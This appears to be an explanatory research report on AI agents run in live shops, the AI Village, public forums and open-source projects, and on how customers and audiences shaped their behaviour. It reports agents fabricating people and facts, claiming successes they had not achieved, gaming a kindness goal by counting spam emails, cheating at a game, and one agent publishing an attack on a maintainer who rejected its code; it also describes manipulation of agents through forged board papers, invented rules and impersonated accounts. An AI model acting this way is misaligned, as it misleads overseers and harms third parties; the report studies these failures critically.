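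The first version used Sonnet 3.7 without a manager. When only a few colleagues could write to Claudius, it refused to order a PlayStation 5, sell cigarettes or stock underwear. Then the newspaper opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. Over more than 140 messages, one reporter persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour giveaway. Another journalist accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, and Claudius set every price to zero.

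It also bought a PlayStation, a live fish and wine, and gave them all away. By then, it had lost more than $1,000, which OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) also records. The newspaper's headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, perhaps because staff returned the PlayStation. A person had to approve purchases in this version, so human decisions contributed to the loss.

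The second version used Sonnet 4.5, had Seymour Cash as its manager, and could place orders of up to $80 without human approval. At first, it rejected price cuts and unusual requests. Then the reporter who had argued for the Soviet machine posted forged company papers, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit.

Claudius warned Cash that the minutes appeared to be fake, and Cash demanded confirmation from other supposed board members. But after the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the board's decision and everything became free again, even though the agents had recognised the fraud. A harness that accepted policy changes only from Andon Labs' account would not have relied on the agents' judgement.

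Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window, the most text a model can read at once, had filled up. In Vending-Bench, the day an agent's memory filled up correlated only weakly with the day its sales stopped (0.17 across nine models). That result weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out for the newsroom, where much of the text in the window was written to change the agent's mind.

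### How approval replaces profit

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) has the clearest example of a wrong signal. It covers seven vending machines at AI and related companies. The machines had over 500 users and $14,000 in sales, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit.

A customer asked one agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, to begin every message with scores for trust and business, and it did. During a promotion, another customer asked to buy $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent rated him 10 out of 10 on both and agreed, then let him use the new credit to pay the $1,000. It also offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone questioned the promotion's finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders, so most of these losses were never realized.

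Even a small preference for approval can change a decision. In an invented example, a cube costs the shop $80 and is priced at $100, and a customer asks to buy it for $60.

| Reply | Expected profit | Customer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, with a 30% chance that the customer pays full price | $6 | 3 out of 10 |
| Agree | −$20 | 9 out of 10 |

Refusing the discount leaves the shop $26 better off than agreeing to it, but agreeing gains 6 rating points. An agent that values each point at more than $4.33 will therefore sell at a loss. Agreeing may cost the shop more than $26, because in Project Vend other customers used one person's discount to claim their own.

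Timing makes approval a stronger cue than a loss, because thanks appear in the conversation within seconds, while a loss appears later in an account balance. In the first phase, Claudius also didn't always see an item's cost. Both companies suspect that training models to be helpful assistants made the problem worse, but neither compared the shopkeeper with one trained differently.

Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal often helped. The reminder gave the agent no new facts about costs or customers, which suggests it had been following another cue rather than lacking information.

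The agent's response to the false company rule at the newspaper is weaker evidence of approval-seeking, because a shopkeeper who cared only about profit might also give in to the demand for free goods if it believed it had broken a real rule. The agent more clearly failed to check the claim before accepting it, although a tendency to agree with people could have contributed.

The live agents may also have made things up to satisfy customers. An agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b told an Andon Labs employee that a pricing team reviewed its decisions, then named four people who didn't exist. According to Andon Labs, nearly all the deception it found in its live machines involved inventing something to please a customer. In the later simulations, agents lied to suppliers to make money.

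### Larger shops in 2026

Andon Labs next gave agents larger businesses to run. In San Francisco, Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model, received $100,000 to open a shop called Andon Market. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the shop has two human employees and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month.

By April, the shop had lost about $13,000 and needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few workers for a busy weekend. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a report from the news site SFGate that the shop had no customers and was still losing money fast.

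These losses don't require any pressure from customers, because rent alone costs about $250 a day, even when nobody is in the shop to ask for a discount. Luna did have to manage staff, though. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had lost track of its own lateness policy and needed a reminder, which could have been excessive leniency or just a memory failure.

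An AI agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a favourable account of the café's first two weeks. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, puts the café's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor, but that figure doesn't account for costs. Mona also accepted promotional offers and lost money on an event to gain publicity. Publicity can be a sensible investment for a new café, but it is a misleading sign of success if the agent never checks whether it brings in customers.

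### What the simulation could and could not reveal

| Failure | Simulated shop | Live shops |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a small problem as a catastrophe | A late delivery led to a report to the FBI | A delay in refunds led a managing agent to write about a "nuclear" payment crisis |
| Stopping work | Agents gave up or waited for days without restocking | Urgent messages crowded out useful work |
| Selling below cost | Possible through bad pricing | Customers asked for it and often got it |
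| Accepting false authority | No customer could claim any in the original version | Invented rules, votes and board papers changed the agent's behaviour |
| Deception | Later models lied to suppliers for money | Agents invented facts to satisfy customers |

The simulation revealed poor long-term planning and exaggerated reactions to small setbacks, but not that a customer could change the purpose of the business by talking to the agent. Discounts won by persuasion and false claims of authority appeared only when people could write to the agent.

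One identity failure also required more than one person, but it was mainly caused by the harness. Andon Labs' Slack connection originally showed the agent only people's names, so customers were able to copy an employee's profile and persuade the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received one, because a person still had to approve the order. Checking permanent account IDs could have exposed the copy, as with the false "Chris" who deceived Ash.

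### Other explanations for the difference

The most profitable agents in simulation used models from 2026, while the agents that gave away stock in offices used models from 2025. Sonnet 3.7 might have been a poor shopkeeper even if customers had never spoken to it, and GPT-6 Sol might resist the journalists. TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 refused refunds, which suggests that a newer model could be too hard on customers instead of too soft, but that happened in simulation.

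Between the phases of Project Vend, Claudius also got better models, tools and instructions at about the same time, so no one change explains the improvement. Anthropic adds that its employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from these customers asking for fewer deals.

Live agents also had a wider range of products. The simulated machine sold ordinary snacks and drinks, while Claudius could take special orders for nearly anything. Unfamiliar requests gave it more chances to misjudge a cost, even when the customer wasn't haggling. The number of requests may also matter. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the agent was good at a single task but got "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred requests at once.

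Most of the customers were unusual. People at the technology companies tried to fool the agents several times a day, which Andon Labs acknowledges made the trials less realistic. The journalists were invited to break the system and lost nothing if the shop went bankrupt. Ordinary shoppers might ask for fewer discounts, but a public shop could also attract people with more to gain from fraud.

Finally, each version had only one run in the newsroom. Simulated runs of the same model varied enormously, so one bankruptcy is weak evidence of how often the same agent would fail. The change in Claudius's behaviour after the channel opened to nearly 70 people is some evidence that the larger group affected it, but by then the agent had also been running longer and had read many more messages.

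### A trial that would isolate the customers

A matched trial would keep the model, harness, instructions, starting money, products and costs the same, and change only how customers reach the agent. Researchers could record what people in a live shop want and the most they would pay, then present the same demand in four ways:

1. **Silent purchases:** customers buy or leave, as in the original Vending-Bench.
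2. **Order forms:** the agent also sees which products people want, but no conversation.
3. **Ordinary chat:** customers ask for the same products in their own words, without haggling.
4. **Chat with pressure:** customers also ask for discounts and make false claims of authority.

Comparing the second and third conditions would measure the effect of conversation, and comparing the third and fourth would measure the effect of pressure. Adding irrelevant text to the shorter conditions would help test whether a full context window explains the result. Researchers could test discounts and false authority separately to see which does more harm.

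The trial would need many runs because profits vary so much. A common rule for the number of runs per condition is 16(*s*/*d*)², where *s* is the standard deviation of profit between runs and *d* is the difference worth detecting. That many runs gives about an 80% chance of finding a real difference of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level. If *s* were $1,000 and *d* were $500, each condition would need 64 runs, or 256 in total.

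That is feasible in simulation but not with office fridges. Simulated customers tend to be more polite than real ones, so researchers would also need some live shops, randomly assigned to use order forms or open chat. In the live shops, they could measure how often the agent accepts a request that loses money, which happens far more often than a bankruptcy. The analysis would have to group requests by shop, because one successful request for a discount encourages the next.

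## The AI Village with and without viewers in the chat

The AI Village is a group of AI agents whose work anyone can watch online. The non-profit Sage has run it every weekday since April 2025. For the first few months, viewers could also write to the agents, as customers did in the live shops. Sage then closed the chat to viewers but kept giving the agents open-ended goals. This change allows a rough comparison of the agents with and without outside messages.

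### How the Village works

Each agent has its own computer, with internet access and an email account, and all the agents share a group chat. Sage's staff post a goal, such as raising money for charity, and the agents usually spend one to four weeks on it. After about 40 actions, an agent writes notes on what to remember and starts a new session with them. A mistake in the notes can therefore mislead the agent for weeks.

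The Village began with four agents that ran for two hours a day. In 2026, the outside observer Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, counted 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

Sage has published conflicting dates for when the chat closed to viewers. According to the FAQ on its blog, AI Village, viewers could write to the agents from April to August 2025. In Sage's review of the year, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky writes that the chat closed midway through a merchandise-selling contest, which ran from late June to mid-July.

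### Viewers who helped and viewers who distracted

The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible. AI Village's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the first donation page, posted on Twitter and sent out a press release.

Viewers helped the agents fix some very basic mistakes. Several agents repeatedly typed an email's subject into the recipient field, and people in the chat kept stepping in to help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank donors, it made up an email address, and a person had to point out that debugging would not make the address work.

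Other viewers distracted the agents from the fundraiser. They got o1 to play Wordle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to program an arcade game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch cat videos and Gemini 2.5 Pro to teach maths in Spanish. Sage introduced chat moderation earlier than it had planned. But the agents also wasted time without encouragement, writing so many progress trackers and reports that staff had to urge them to do something else.

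Viewers also exposed a false report during the next goal, an event in a San Francisco park that drew 23 people. They pressed for a vote on whether OpenAI's o3 should stay in charge. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts that o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then counted the votes and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3.

Viewers both helped and sabotaged the agents in the merchandise contest. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary that a language model wrote for Sage's website, describes viewers solving CAPTCHAs. Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes trying to create its shop before a viewer noticed that its name was too long. Other viewers posted fake market news, including a 225% surge in squirrel merchandise. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to squirrel designs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a squirrel shirt.

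These viewers had no authority over the agents, but their messages appeared in the same chat as staff messages. The agents could not reliably tell useful advice about a shop's name from a joke about squirrels.

### What continued after the chat closed

After the chat closed, viewers could no longer use it to request games and favours, but the agents still drifted from their goals. In an August contest to complete as many online games as possible, GPT-5 started making spreadsheets of which agents were winning, according to Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?*. By October, staff were letting the agents choose their own goals as long as they made no more spreadsheets.

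Agents also claimed successes they hadn't achieved. Claude Opus 4 reported completing more than 50 tests of its own abilities after doing only a fraction of the work. In the games contest, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at Mahjong when it hadn't matched a single pair of tiles. AI Digest's machine-written timeline still lists it as having finished the game and probably won the contest, so an evaluator relying on such summaries would have recorded a failure as a win.

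The agents also repeated each other's errors. The Claude agents had trouble telling themselves apart. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes Claude Haiku 4.5 introducing itself as new to the Village on day 238, apparently because it had copied a newcomer's post.

These failures all began before the chat closed. While viewers could still write, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people for the park event, and the other agents treated it as real for more than eight hours. Public messages therefore can't be the main cause of the false reports or the spreadsheets. Human correction didn't always help either. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day looking for a document they had made up. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them.

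### What newer models changed

Tekofsky found large improvements by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habits of abandoning goals in favor of spreadsheets and inventing resources. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 8.

Newer agents can also work while sending fewer messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 21 messages and 176 computer actions per hour over its time in the Village (AI Digest, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*), while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3 messages and 169 actions (AI Digest, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*). The older model often got stuck and posted hundreds of near-identical announcements that it would wait. The two agents worked on partly different goals, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

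In June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that a hostile adversary controlled its computer. Staff had rescued it from a similar state in 2025, but this time they asked the other agents to help it. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that the agents got it to run network tests, which disproved the theory, and that it was working again the same afternoon.

Some problems remained in milder or different forms. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the work but tended to announce success too early. GPT-5.4 kept searching the Village's history to monitor what everyone was doing, a new kind of busywork. Sage's *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that GPT-5.5 cheated at Wordle. However, it also reports that agents had not turned to desperate strategies when given goals Sage considers impossible, such as reducing global poverty and suffering. Sage suggests this is because nobody rewards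 or selects its agents for success.

Agents also stopped too soon. After a run of broken sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress, then quit 80 minutes early. Sage eventually added automatic reminders for idle agents.

### From charity emails to Rob Pike

In October 2025, Sage asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents built a tool that checks which benefits a person can claim, and the Claude agents began emailing charities about it. In November, they emailed journalists to promote a puzzle game. In two weeks of emailing, they tried to send about 300 messages, most of which contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Some accounts, including an early version of Sage's own, describe all 300 as sent.

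One false claim grew as the agents passed it on:

1. The charity Heifer International turned down the benefits tool in two separate replies.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to other organisations that Heifer had adopted it.
4. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was introducing it worldwide, although its own notes recorded the rejection.

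The emails about the game mostly started out accurate and became false after 5 to 10 messages. A test that asked for a single email could have missed this.

On 22 December, Sage gave the agents a new goal of doing as many random acts of kindness as possible. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the instructions, under which an act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents instead counted the emails they sent. By Christmas Day, their tally had reached 157, with one confirmed warm reply.

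Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the Village's public logs to reconstruct what happened next. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. It found his email address in the record of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It wrote and sent the email within about six minutes, checked that its "sent" folder had grown from 58 to 59 messages, and declared the act complete.

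Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky, attacked the AI industry for its effects on the planet and society, and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop" to the thank-you email he received. The software developer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not kindness.

Willison, a programmer, objected mainly to agents sending such unsolicited emails to real people without human review, because he believed a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He considered the errors in the emails a secondary problem. He also thought that signing them with the model's name misled some readers into blaming Anthropic.

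Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, replied that the agents needed email so that Sage could see how well they handled real tasks, such as organising events. He thought the emails had probably wasted little time, but accepted that Sage should probably have acted when the agents first wrote to charities. On 26 December, staff told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. The agents then began preparing contributions to strangers' software projects, and staff ruled those out too.

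Sage later required agents to request approval before contacting people who had not written to them first. Staff approve a message only if they expect it to substantially benefit the recipient. The system still depends on agents following instructions, because they have open internet access. As Willison pointed out, an agent without its official account could sign up for free email elsewhere.

### How a friendly goal produces spam

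A person who writes a thank-you letter gives up some time, which limits how many letters that person sends. An agent with an open goal has no such limit. In simplified form, its gain from one more message is

$$G = p\,b - q\,h - k.$$

Here *p* is the chance that the recipient appreciates the message, and *b* is the credit the agent gets if they do. The chance that the message annoys them is *q*, and *h* is the penalty the agent counts if it does. The penalty for sending any message is *k*.

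Suppose 2% of recipients appreciate a message, 10% find it annoying, and the agent gains one point for each appreciated message. If it loses no points for sending messages or annoying people, it gains an average of 0.02 points per message and should keep writing. If it also loses one point for each annoyed recipient, the average becomes a loss of 0.08 points, and it should stop.

Sage's original rule gave *b* a value but left *h* and *k* at zero, so it would have rewarded spam even if the agents had followed it exactly. The agents made this worse by counting sent emails instead, so every message earned a point whether or not anyone liked it. Unlike a reply loop between agents, the emailing can continue even if nobody answers.

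It also requires no wish to harm or deceive. When Sage reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning from 2025, it found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. Such a search can miss intentions that an agent never wrote down or that a summary left out. In an earlier review of false claims in the Claude agents' emails, Sage found no stated intention to lie or exaggerate, and the formula explains the volume without one.

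### Testing the before-and-after comparison

In spring 2026, Sage repeated the charity goal for a similar number of hours without viewers in the chat. The agents raised about a quarter as much money. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to weaker interest from viewers, who had been the main donors in 2025.

| | 2025 fundraiser | 2026 fundraiser |
|---|---|---|
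| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Viewers in the chat | Yes | No |
| Agents | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1, GPT-4o and others | Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others |
| Approaching strangers | No general ban | Restricted |
| Novelty | First fundraiser run by AI agents | Agents already common at work |
| Main audience for promotion | People | Other AI agents |

The 2026 agents were more capable, and they built several websites and made a promotional video. But they directed most of their promotion at other agents, who were unlikely to donate. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Kozobarich adds that the agents put more effort into proving that the donation links were genuine than into reaching donors, partly because of the rules on contacting people.

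The total raised in 2025 is a poor measure of the agents' ability because it also depended on the viewers. Their generosity and help made the agents look more capable than they were, while their requests for games and tutoring made the agents look less capable. Nobody measured either effect, so we can't tell whether the agents would have raised more or less if the same people had watched in silence.

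The comparison within 2025 has similar problems. Sage closed the chat because newer models could manage without help, so better performance afterwards may reflect the better models. Whichever closing date is right, another important change also happened soon before or after it. The daily running time rose from two hours to three on 18 July, and three new models joined on 18 August.

The merchandise contest could offer the cleanest comparison, because the same four agents competed throughout and, if Tekofsky's date is right, did so partly with viewers and partly without. But Sage's summaries don't give separate sales figures for the two parts. Even if they did, sales might have risen in the second part because the shops were open for longer.

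After the chat closed, people could still email the agents, buy their products and subscribe to their blogs. Tekofsky describes the agents' later achievements, including 98 subscribers to one blog and 39 participants in an experiment, as almost fully autonomous, but notes that their audience and customers often came from the Village's viewers. An agent without such an audience might have attracted far fewer people.

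Sage has informally tested some other explanations. It ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different harness for four months and noticed no major difference in ability, so the Village's own software probably wasn't limiting that model much. In a few experiments, a single agent usually did about as well on a Village goal as the whole group, which makes it harder to credit the group for a success. Sage gives few details of these experiments.

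Each model also had only one continuing copy in the main Village, with one set of memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief that its computer was broken may have come from the model itself, or from early notes that led it to treat every later misclick as another fault.

Sage acknowledges these limits. Tekofsky calls the Village an existence proof: it shows what current agents can do but not how often they would do it elsewhere. Sage has also compared the project to anthropology in a real village. The records are detailed enough to support more precise work, and *AI Village*, from the research training programme MATS, invites researchers to run experimental versions that test specific hypotheses. Researchers could measure the effect of viewers' messages, which the 2025 change could not isolate, by running two copies of the Village with the same models, memories and goal and letting viewers send messages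 to only one.

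## Agents on public platforms and the pull of an audience

Sage could close the AI Village's chat to viewers, but an agent that posts on a social network or offers code to a public project has little control over who reacts. An audience could change the agent's behaviour in three ways. A developer could train the model on the posts people liked best. The agent could read likes and replies as it works and start trying to get more of them, much as the Project Vend shopkeeper seems to have sought its customers' approval. It might also write differently just because its instructions mention an audience. The clearest controlled evidence is about training.

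### Training a model to win approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to win over readers while staying faithful to the source material. For a sales pitch, the training had four steps:

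1. The model wrote two pitches for the same product, reasoning in writing before each.
2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, who commented on both pitches and chose one. One of the characters was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. The model learned to reproduce the pitch that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning behind it.
4. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

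With text feedback, training minimises the average of

$$-\log \pi(m_{\text{win}} \mid a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2).$$

Here *a* is the product description, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two pitches, *m*_win is the preferred one and *tᵢ* is the comment from character *i*. π is the model's probability of writing a text, and λ is the weight on the comments, set to 1. The formula doesn't compare the pitch with the facts, and accuracy is required only by an instruction in the prompt.

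El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on new products, candidates and articles. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference. GPT-4o checked the texts for problems, and people who reviewed 100 of its judgements agreed with 88. The table gives percentages for text feedback.

| Task and problem | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: texts with the problem, before and after | Llama: win rate | Llama: texts with the problem, before and after |
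|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | 50.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 55.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections, disinformation | 53.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 | 54.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Elections, populist language | 53.0 | 26.7 → 29.9 | 54.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media, disinformation | 57.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 | 52.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Social media, encouraging harm | 57.5 | 1.6 → 1.9 | 52.4 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Nine of the ten problem rates rose. The exception was Llama, which became more popular on social media while inventing less.

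The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, corresponds to about three more posts containing disinformation in every hundred. Its abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different training runs. Llama trained without text feedback had a 6.3% gain in sales and a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. Llama trained with text feedback had a 5.9% gain and a 14.0% rise.

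"Disinformation" here means only numbers that GPT-4o found in a model's text but not in the source article. For example, a trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. This measure includes harmless invented figures and misses false claims that contain no numbers.

The results also depend on who is in the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Approval rose again, as did misrepresentation (by 18% on average) and populist language (by 19% on average). Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harm fell slightly.

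In a test with 38 participants, real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the simulated result. But nobody trained a model on real people's choices. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims, which might make lying less rewarding.

The experiment also lacks a model trained on randomly chosen pitches, so some of the extra misrepresentation could come from the additional training itself rather than from the audience's preferences.

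### Approval in training and an audience in use

The experiment shows that selecting texts by popularity can teach a model habits that its instructions forbid. Because the models wrote one message at a time and never saw a reply, the experiment can't show that an agent becomes less honest when people are watching, or that an agent will chase likes once it is online.

Researchers could test the effect of being watched by giving identical copies of an untrained agent the same tasks and varying only the audience. Some copies would write privately, some would be told that their posts are public, and others would also see how many likes their posts receive. Any difference between the copies would come from the audience rather than from earlier training.

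An operator could also create some of the same pressure without any training, by rewriting an agent's instructions until its posts become popular. This is one reason a public agent's instructions matter so much.

### What agents posted on Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit that opened to AI agents in late January 2026. People may read it but are not supposed to post. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, the harness used in the two-week live trial. Once an owner installs Moltbook's instructions, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

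*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook's homepage advertised more than 2.8 million agents. Far fewer took part. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found that 120,811 agents had written a post.

A large share of the posts were automated promotion. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, examined a million posts from the first month and found that 57.2% were standard messages for creating units of a cryptocurrency-style token. On 9 February, agents posted 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's total. Across all posts, 30.4% had a title that appeared at least three times.

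The exact share is uncertain because the two collections give different counts for the busiest days. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a surge to about 149,000 posts a day on 11 and 12 February, far below the count by Feng and colleagues for 9 February. Moltbook's own spam filter flagged about 132,000 posts, while Feng and colleagues counted roughly 597,000 token messages, so the filter caught less than a quarter of them even if every post it flagged was a token message.

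Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the token messages in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. In 34% of these posts, agents objected to the messages.

There was little conversation in the data from Zerhoudi and colleagues. No comments appeared on 59.6% of posts, and 91.4% of authors whose posts did receive comments never joined the discussion. A classifier found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases. This is some evidence that agents ignored what they were answering, though the classifier would also count a joke or a word of thanks as unconnected. Half of the first comments arrived within a minute, but that speed alone doesn't show that agents ignored the posts, since a language model can read a post in seconds.

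Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% also went quiet more than two days before the 40 days ended. This isn't good evidence of freezing, because their owners may have switched them off.

### Did votes change what agents did?

Most agents hardly used votes, which suggests that approval did not attract them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and the agent with the highest reputation score had written only four posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

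Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that votes carried no information about quality. Their evidence is that upvotes were almost unrelated to a post's length or whether it contained a link, but neither is a good measure of quality.

Their explanation for the lack of voting is more convincing. They compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes during the 40 days. Limits on posting and filters on content changed behaviour immediately. Advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. Agents commented because the checklist covered commenting, so a high comment count did not mean that a post interested anyone.

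Feng and colleagues reach a different conclusion, that agents respond strongly to upvotes. For each agent, they found the post with the most upvotes and calculated

$$r = \frac{\text{posts written after it}}{\text{all posts}}.$$

They interpret a value above 0.5 as increased posting after a reward. But an agent that posts once a day for 20 days and has its greatest success on day 5 scores 0.75 without changing its pace. The ratio mostly measures how early the success came. Comparing posts per day before and after the success would be more informative.

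They also report that agents' posts matched their stated interests less well after a success. Upvotes may have had nothing to do with this, because the match weakened over time anyway. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity between their profiles and their writing fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh.

### How much people steered Moltbook's agents

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and announced the end of humanity. People could have written any of these posts or told agents to write them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents then registered. A flaw in the site also let outsiders post as any agent. Even so, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes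 interaction on Moltbook as involving no people.

Li tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person prompting it at odd moments would make those intervals irregular. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

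Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena to their first posters. Four started with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one resulted from Moltbook's design and one was unclear.

Li's measure has serious weaknesses. A program that posts in bursts can look human because its timing is also irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest agents, including one with nearly 59,000 actions and a typical gap of about a hundredth of a second, too short for a person typing. Their calculation included comments and Li's did not, but bursts of posts would distort Li's measure in the same way. Conversely, a person could schedule an advertisement every four hours and appear autonomous.

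A 44-hour shutdown in early February may have distorted the results further. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, except during the shutdown. If the calculation counts the shutdown as a gap, nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 give an average of 8 hours and a standard deviation of 12. The coefficient of variation is then 1.5, which makes this regular agent look human-influenced.

Li instead uses the shutdown to support the method. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The difference would be smaller if the comparison used the 54.8% from the main results. It also suggests only that these agents had attentive owners, who may or may not have told them what to write. Promotional wording and the characteristics of owners' Twitter accounts didn't match the timing categories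 either.

Li's evidence on comment farming is stronger because it doesn't depend on that measure. Four accounts, coordinated to within a second, wrote 32% of all comments, and their share of activity fell to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened. Whoever set up those accounts had far more influence on what the forum looked like than a typical owner.

### A rejected contribution to matplotlib

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The task was labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him by name.

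In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib required a person to be involved in every new contribution. He had also found the improvement himself and left it for a beginner to learn from, and he spent longer describing the task than it would have taken him to write the code. The project later decided against the change anyway, because the gain was too fragile and varied between machines.

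The agent's post was about 1,100 words long and accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". Shambaugh reports that it contained obvious factual errors. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

By Shambaugh's informal estimate, about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually when people had followed a link to its post rather than to his account or the original discussion. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using AI-generated quotations falsely attributed to him, and later retracted the article.

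The attack is weak evidence that an audience's approval led the agent to misbehave. The agent published the post before the public had reacted, apparently to pressure the person who had refused its code. The agent apologized after criticism, but its operator had also told it to act more professionally, so either could have prompted the apology.

### What the agent's instructions said

The operator later came forward anonymously and described the setup as a social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, run its own scheduled tasks and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. They kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

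They also shared the file that defined its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and never back down when it was right. Other instructions were not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. The file contained no instructions to attack people and none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

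The file invited the agent to edit it, and the operator said they didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Spelling mistakes suggest that a person wrote some of the text, but other lines look machine-written. The agent had also used Moltbook and might have picked up ideas there.

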